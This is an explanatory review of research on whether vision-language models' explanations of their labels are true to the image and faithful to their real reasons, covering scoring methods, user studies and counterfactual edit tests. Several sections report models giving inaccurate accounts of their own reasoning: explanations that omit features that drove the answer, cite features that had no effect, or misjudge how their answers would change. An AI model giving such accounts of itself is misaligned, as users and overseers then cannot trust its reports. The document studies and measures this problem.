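The study's title, *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, refers to a fall in accuracy as the explanation format became more formal:

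| Accuracy (%) | Label only | Prose | Feature list | Rules | Logic axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.4 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 95.1 | 92.7 | 93.8 | 92.4 | 83.0 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 88.5 | 90.3 | 88.5 | 86.5 | 88.9 |
| All four | 93.8 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 90.1 |

Average accuracy falls at every step, from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with axioms, but most of the drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B when it explains in axioms. Without that model, the average would go from 93.3% to 92.5%. LLaMA 4 Scout did slightly better with prose or axioms than with the label alone. Most of the individual figures have standard errors of one to two points, so the study is good evidence that axioms lower Qwen3 VL 8B's accuracy, but weak evidence that explaining lowers accuracy in general.

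Qwen3 VL 8B's axioms mostly left out whatever led the model to its labels. They named almost nothing in the image, yet 83.0% of the labels were correct, compared with about 36% expected from guessing. The prompt placed the explanation before the label, so the model typically wrote a nearly empty justification and then the correct class.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Believing without Seeing* tests the link between explanation scores and correctness more directly, for visual question answering. It scores each explanation for visual fidelity (the share of its visual details that a verifier confirms) and contrastiveness (how strongly it supports the chosen answer over the alternatives). LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o each answered and explained 500 questions from each of three datasets, A-OKVQA (multiple-choice questions that need common sense), VizWiz (questions that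 blind people asked about their own phone photographs) and MMMU-Pro (questions from many academic disciplines).

The researchers took the average score for explanations of correct answers and subtracted the average for explanations of wrong ones. The table gives this gap, averaged over the three models:

| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
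| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | -0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Product of the two | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 |
| Agreement with common sense | 0.031 | -0.006 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

Multiplying visual fidelity by contrastiveness helps because each score can be high despite a fault that lowers the other. An explanation that invents a detail to rule out the other answers might get 0.9 for contrastiveness and 0.3 for visual fidelity, and one that is accurate but vague might get 0.3 and 0.9, so both would have a product of 0.27.

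The scores in the last row come from an existing model that rates how well a text fits with common sense. They barely separate right answers from wrong ones, so a sensible-sounding explanation is almost no reason to believe the answer.

A score that varies more can have a wider gap between correct and wrong predictions without separating them any better. The team therefore also measured calibration error, which treats a score as the probability that the answer is right. If explanations with a score of 0.8 go with correct answers 80% of the time, the error at that score is zero. The plain average of the two scores had the lowest error (0.197), followed by their product (0.234), contrastiveness alone (0.254) and visual fidelity alone (0.279). The product may have done worse than the average because multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a smaller number (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64).

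For some tasks, the model's own confidence is a simpler signal. The researchers compared the product with LLaVA's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the first word of its answer. On A-OKVQA, confidence had a somewhat smaller gap than the product (0.252 against 0.320) but a much lower calibration error (0.046 against 0.164). On the harder MMMU-Pro, confidence had a much higher calibration error than the product (0.356 against 0.144). Choosing between two to four labelled classes is probably closer to A-OKVQA, so a classifier's confidence is worth trying first for predicting whether its label is right.

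### The reversed results on VizWiz

On VizWiz, GPT-4o's explanations of wrong answers scored higher than its explanations of right ones, by 0.097 for contrastiveness and 0.082 for the product. For visual fidelity, explanations of right answers scored 0.024 higher, as expected. None of these three differences was statistically significant, but they differ greatly from the results on A-OKVQA, where the gap in GPT-4o's product score was 0.266.

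*Believing without Seeing* says the dataset's answer key is at fault. For one photograph the accepted answer was "tall buildings", so GPT-4o was marked wrong for correctly identifying downtown Toronto. An expert reviewed 20 answers from each model that were marked wrong but had explanations with a visual fidelity above 0.9. Twelve of GPT-4o's answers were valid, compared with 5 of Qwen's and 3 of LLaVA's. GPT-4o loses points this way more often because its answers are more specific.

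This account is believable, and the order of the three models fits it. But the expert picked cases by visual fidelity, which hadn't reversed, and checked only 20 per model. Correcting the key for all 500 questions and recalculating the gaps would show how much of the reversal the account explains. Contrastiveness was also harder to score on VizWiz because the dataset has no fixed options, so GPT-4o had to make up the wrong answers for comparison. Image classification with a closed list of labels mostly avoids both problems.

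### People who could not see the image

The same researchers then tested whether the scores help people. Participants saw a question and a model's answer and explanation, but not the image. They judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they couldn't tell. The study used 100 questions from A-OKVQA and 100 from VizWiz, with 30 participants per dataset for each way of presenting the scores.

On A-OKVQA, participants who also saw the product of the two scores judged answers 11.1 percentage points more accurately than those who saw only the explanation. They believed incorrect answers 15.4 points less often and rejected correct ones 5.3 points less often. Either score alone reduced belief in incorrect answers by only about 2 to 4 points. The effects on VizWiz were in the same direction, and showing participants a random number did not help them as the real scores did.

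The accuracy figures exclude "unsure" responses, so some of the gain could come from people declining to judge the hardest cases. People also seem to have relied on the number more than on what it measured. Participants did about equally well when the researchers relabelled the same numbers, for instance by showing the product as generic "AI confidence". This is good evidence for showing people a number that tracks correctness, but weaker evidence about whether they understood what was wrong with an explanation.

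### Why a plausible explanation need not be faithful

An explanation can pass every test described so far and still misreport why the model chose its label. Suppose two classifiers both label the photograph "western grebe" and write, "The bird has a red eye," but one chose the label based on the eye and the other based on the lake. Only the first classifier's explanation is faithful. Any score calculated from the image, label and text would be the same for both, so no such score can measure faithfulness, however good the judge is.

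Human ratings have the same limit, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out for those in *e-ViL*.

There is also reason to expect mismatches in practice between an explanation and the features the classifier used. Sammani and Deligiannis, who earlier worked on NLX-GPT, argue that a separate text model trained on human-written explanations learns to produce what annotators want to read. People explain why a bird is a grebe by citing its eyes and plumage, so a model trained on their explanations will cite them too, whatever features the classifier used.

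Even a single model that writes both the label and the explanation can draw on its input differently for each. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, measured how much each part of the input affected the output of four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The images contributed significantly more when the models wrote explanations than when they gave answers. An explanation can therefore be better grounded in the image than the answer it is supposed to explain. These models are old and small, but the argument doesn't depend on their size.

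### The counterfactual test

Finding out what led to a label requires changing the input. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) developed such a test for models that read text. They insert a word or short phrase into the input and check whether the prediction changes. If it changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the insertion, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

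In one example, a model is given a text about a man in a black suit playing an instrument and must predict whether it supports the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It predicts that the text neither supports nor contradicts the sentence, with the explanation that not all men are tall. When Atanasova and colleagues change the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the prediction switches to "contradiction", with the explanation "A man is not a tall person." Adding the colour changed the prediction, but the explanation still gives height as the reason.

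For the grebe, the test would replace the lake with a lawn. If the label changes to "albatross" and the new explanation still mentions only the bird's features, the explanation has left out the background, which caused the change.

Across three text tasks, Atanasova and colleagues found such failures for 31% to 59% of test examples, depending on the task and the model. These rates also depend on how thoroughly the test searches for failures. For one model, random insertions exposed failures in 20% of examples, and adding insertions from a trained editing model raised this to 37% for the same model. Parcalabescu and Frank raise this dependence as a general objection, and also note that different tests of this family have given anything from 0% to 100% faithfulness for the same models and data. They prefer the name "self-consistency tests", because the tests compare a model's outputs with each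 other and use no information about its internal workings.

A model can also pass the test by mentioning everything in the input. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) applied the test to four open language models. Among cases where an inserted word changed the answer, on average 54.81% of the explanations didn't mention that word. This fell to 36.02% when the researchers gave each model a list of the five input words that seemed to matter most and had it revise its explanation. The test can't show whether the revised explanations are more faithful or just mention more of the input's words.

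### Editing images instead of words

Images are harder to edit than sentences, because removing an object can disturb everything around it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests eight open models on about 5,300 items, which draw on about 3,400 photographs. For each item, an image-editing model erases one object from the photograph, and the paper compares the models' answers before and after. As a control, the same editor processes images without removing anything, and this changes the answers less.

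A yes/no version of the test turned out to be nearly useless, because it counts a failure only when the top answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the object. If erasing an object changes 5% of answers and the explanations never mention it, the model still scores 0.95. The study therefore also measures how far the probabilities of the answers move:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

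Here p_k is the probability of answer k for the original image, and p′_k is its probability for the edited one. Suppose that erasing some reeds beside the grebe lowers the probability of "grebe" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises "albatross" from 0.1 to 0.4. The shift is 0.3, although the label stays the same. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanations mention the object. Mentioning every object gives no advantage, because a high score requires a model to mention influential objects more often than unimportant ones.

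The models' explanations often failed to match how the probabilities shifted when objects were removed. They sometimes left out an object whose removal had changed the probabilities a lot, and mentioned one whose removal had changed them very little. Explanations that the models wrote after answering matched the shifts better than reasoning they wrote beforehand. Only reasoning written beforehand can influence the answer, but it doesn't necessarily describe what did influence it.

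In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) edit the image features that a model's explanation cites, then ask the question again. One model identified a racket by its stringed surface. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

The answer doesn't always have to change after an edit. A car with its headlights removed is still recognisable by its tyres and windscreen, so a model can keep its answer as long as it stops citing the headlights. The score is the share of edits after which both the answer and the explanation fit the new image. On 300 image-question pairs, the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60 and the worst scored 0.44. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Gemini's score fell to 0.54, so small differences between models mean little.

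Erasing objects, whether or not the explanation mentions them, can reveal a missing reason, while editing the cited features can reveal that a stated reason didn't affect the prediction. Ding and colleagues' method would miss the lake because the classifier never mentions it, but changing the eye from red to brown might show that the eye had no effect.

A failure in their test is also ambiguous. A model that cites strings on a solid paddle in the edited picture has hallucinated, but its explanation could still be faithful. It may have wrongly detected strings and relied on them, much as models miss a dog's fifth leg because dogs usually have four. Ding and colleagues do caution that passing the test doesn't prove an explanation faithful.

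### Explaining a classifier's mistakes

The cause of a prediction matters most when the prediction is wrong, because someone may want to fix the error. Earlier work such as *What could go wrong?* (2024) looked for sentences describing the conditions in which a vision model does badly, for example a certain kind of lighting or background. *NEMO*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, goes further by requiring an explanation of why a classifier got an image wrong. A judge model scores whether the explanation describes the factor behind the failure.

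This standard differs from accuracy about the image. If the classifier labels a grebe on a lawn as an albatross, the explanation "The bird is on grass, which the classifier associates with albatrosses" would get credit, while "The bird has a white neck and a red eye" would get none, even though it is accurate.

The paper also introduces SciTX, a method that generates such explanations using vision-language models. It compares the misclassified image with contrasting examples, proposes several possible causes, and tests each by editing the image. It picks the cause whose edit moves the prediction furthest towards the true class. For the grebe, it might propose the lawn and the angle of the head, edit each in turn, and find that only replacing the lawn corrects the label. SciTX did better than earlier methods on the benchmark, and AI practitioners ranked its explanations first.

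SciTX runs the experiment before it gives a reason, so its explanations have evidence that a classifier's own account lacks. It can still select the wrong cause. If the lawn caused the mistake, making the eye a brighter red might also correct the label, because a strong cue can outweigh a misleading one. SciTX can also select only from the possible causes it has generated.

Another approach is to isolate the classifier's internal features that were critical to a decision and turn them into words, as Yamauchi (2026) does in *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features*. This ties the explanation to the classifier more closely than asking a language model to justify the label, but it requires access to the classifier's internals, which users of commercial models rarely have.

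### What models report about missing inputs

A simpler way to test a model's account of itself is to withhold a whole input. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten vision-language models part of the information for a task and asked each what it would answer if it had the rest. They then supplied the rest and compared each model's actual answer with its prediction. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, so the findings cover recent systems.

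In one task, the models had to name a film's genres from its plot summary, its poster or both. Adding the missing input changed the answer in a median of 70.1% of cases, but the models predicted a change in a median of only 9.6%. Across all tasks, models and conditions, answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 settings.

The 70.1% is partly due to strict scoring, which counted any difference in the list of genres as a change. Counting only larger differences lowers it to 62.9%. The prompt told models that repeating their current answer was normal. When the researchers removed this hint for two of the models, those models' predicted rate on the film task rose from about 10% to 32%. The models still mostly underestimated the effect.

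The models' descriptions of their earlier answers were also unreliable. Given both the summary and the poster, they classified 48.8% of cases as ones where the summary alone would have produced the same answer and the poster alone would not. When Javadov and colleagues removed each input in turn, this was true in 25.5% of cases. Neither input was enough by itself in 38% of cases, but the models classified only 14.3% this way.

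A smaller test on 55 driving questions comes closest to the grebe example. The researchers split six camera views into two sets of three, and people had already marked which view held the evidence for each answer. When a model's report singled out one set, that set contained the marked view 97.3% of the time. When only one set reproduced the model's answer, that set contained the marked view 86.9% of the time. The models were better at identifying the relevant evidence than at basing their answers on it.

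The same method would help show whether the models in the 2026 classification study relied on the support images or recognised the species from training. Researchers could remove the support images, or swap their labels, and compare the result with the explanations' claims about the examples.

### The case for scoring truth to the image anyway

An explanation's truth to the image can still be worth measuring, even though it reveals so little about the model's reasons, because people use explanations for more than understanding the model. Someone who wants to know whether the bird is a grebe can look at its eye. If the eye is red and only grebes have red eyes, they have a good reason to accept the label, even if the classifier relied on the lake. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished this kind of justification from introspection in 2016.

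A faithful explanation can also be worse for this purpose. "The bird is on a lake" would correctly report the classifier's reason but give the reader almost no grounds for believing the label. The unfaithful explanation would be more useful to a student learning to identify birds.

People can rely on this kind of truth because they can check it, or have someone else check it, without access to the model. For example, a petal count is wrong if it doesn't match the image, whatever happened inside the classifier. People who can't see the image depend even more on the explanation's accuracy, and the user study suggests that they make better decisions when they have a score that partly measures it.

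This defence covers one image at a time. A true and distinctive description supports the label on that photograph, but it doesn't predict what the classifier will do with the next one. A conservation group that wanted to run the classifier on thousands of unchecked photographs would need to know whether it relies on the lake. Testing it on a few dozen pictures of grebes on grass would be more useful for this than any number of well-scored explanations.
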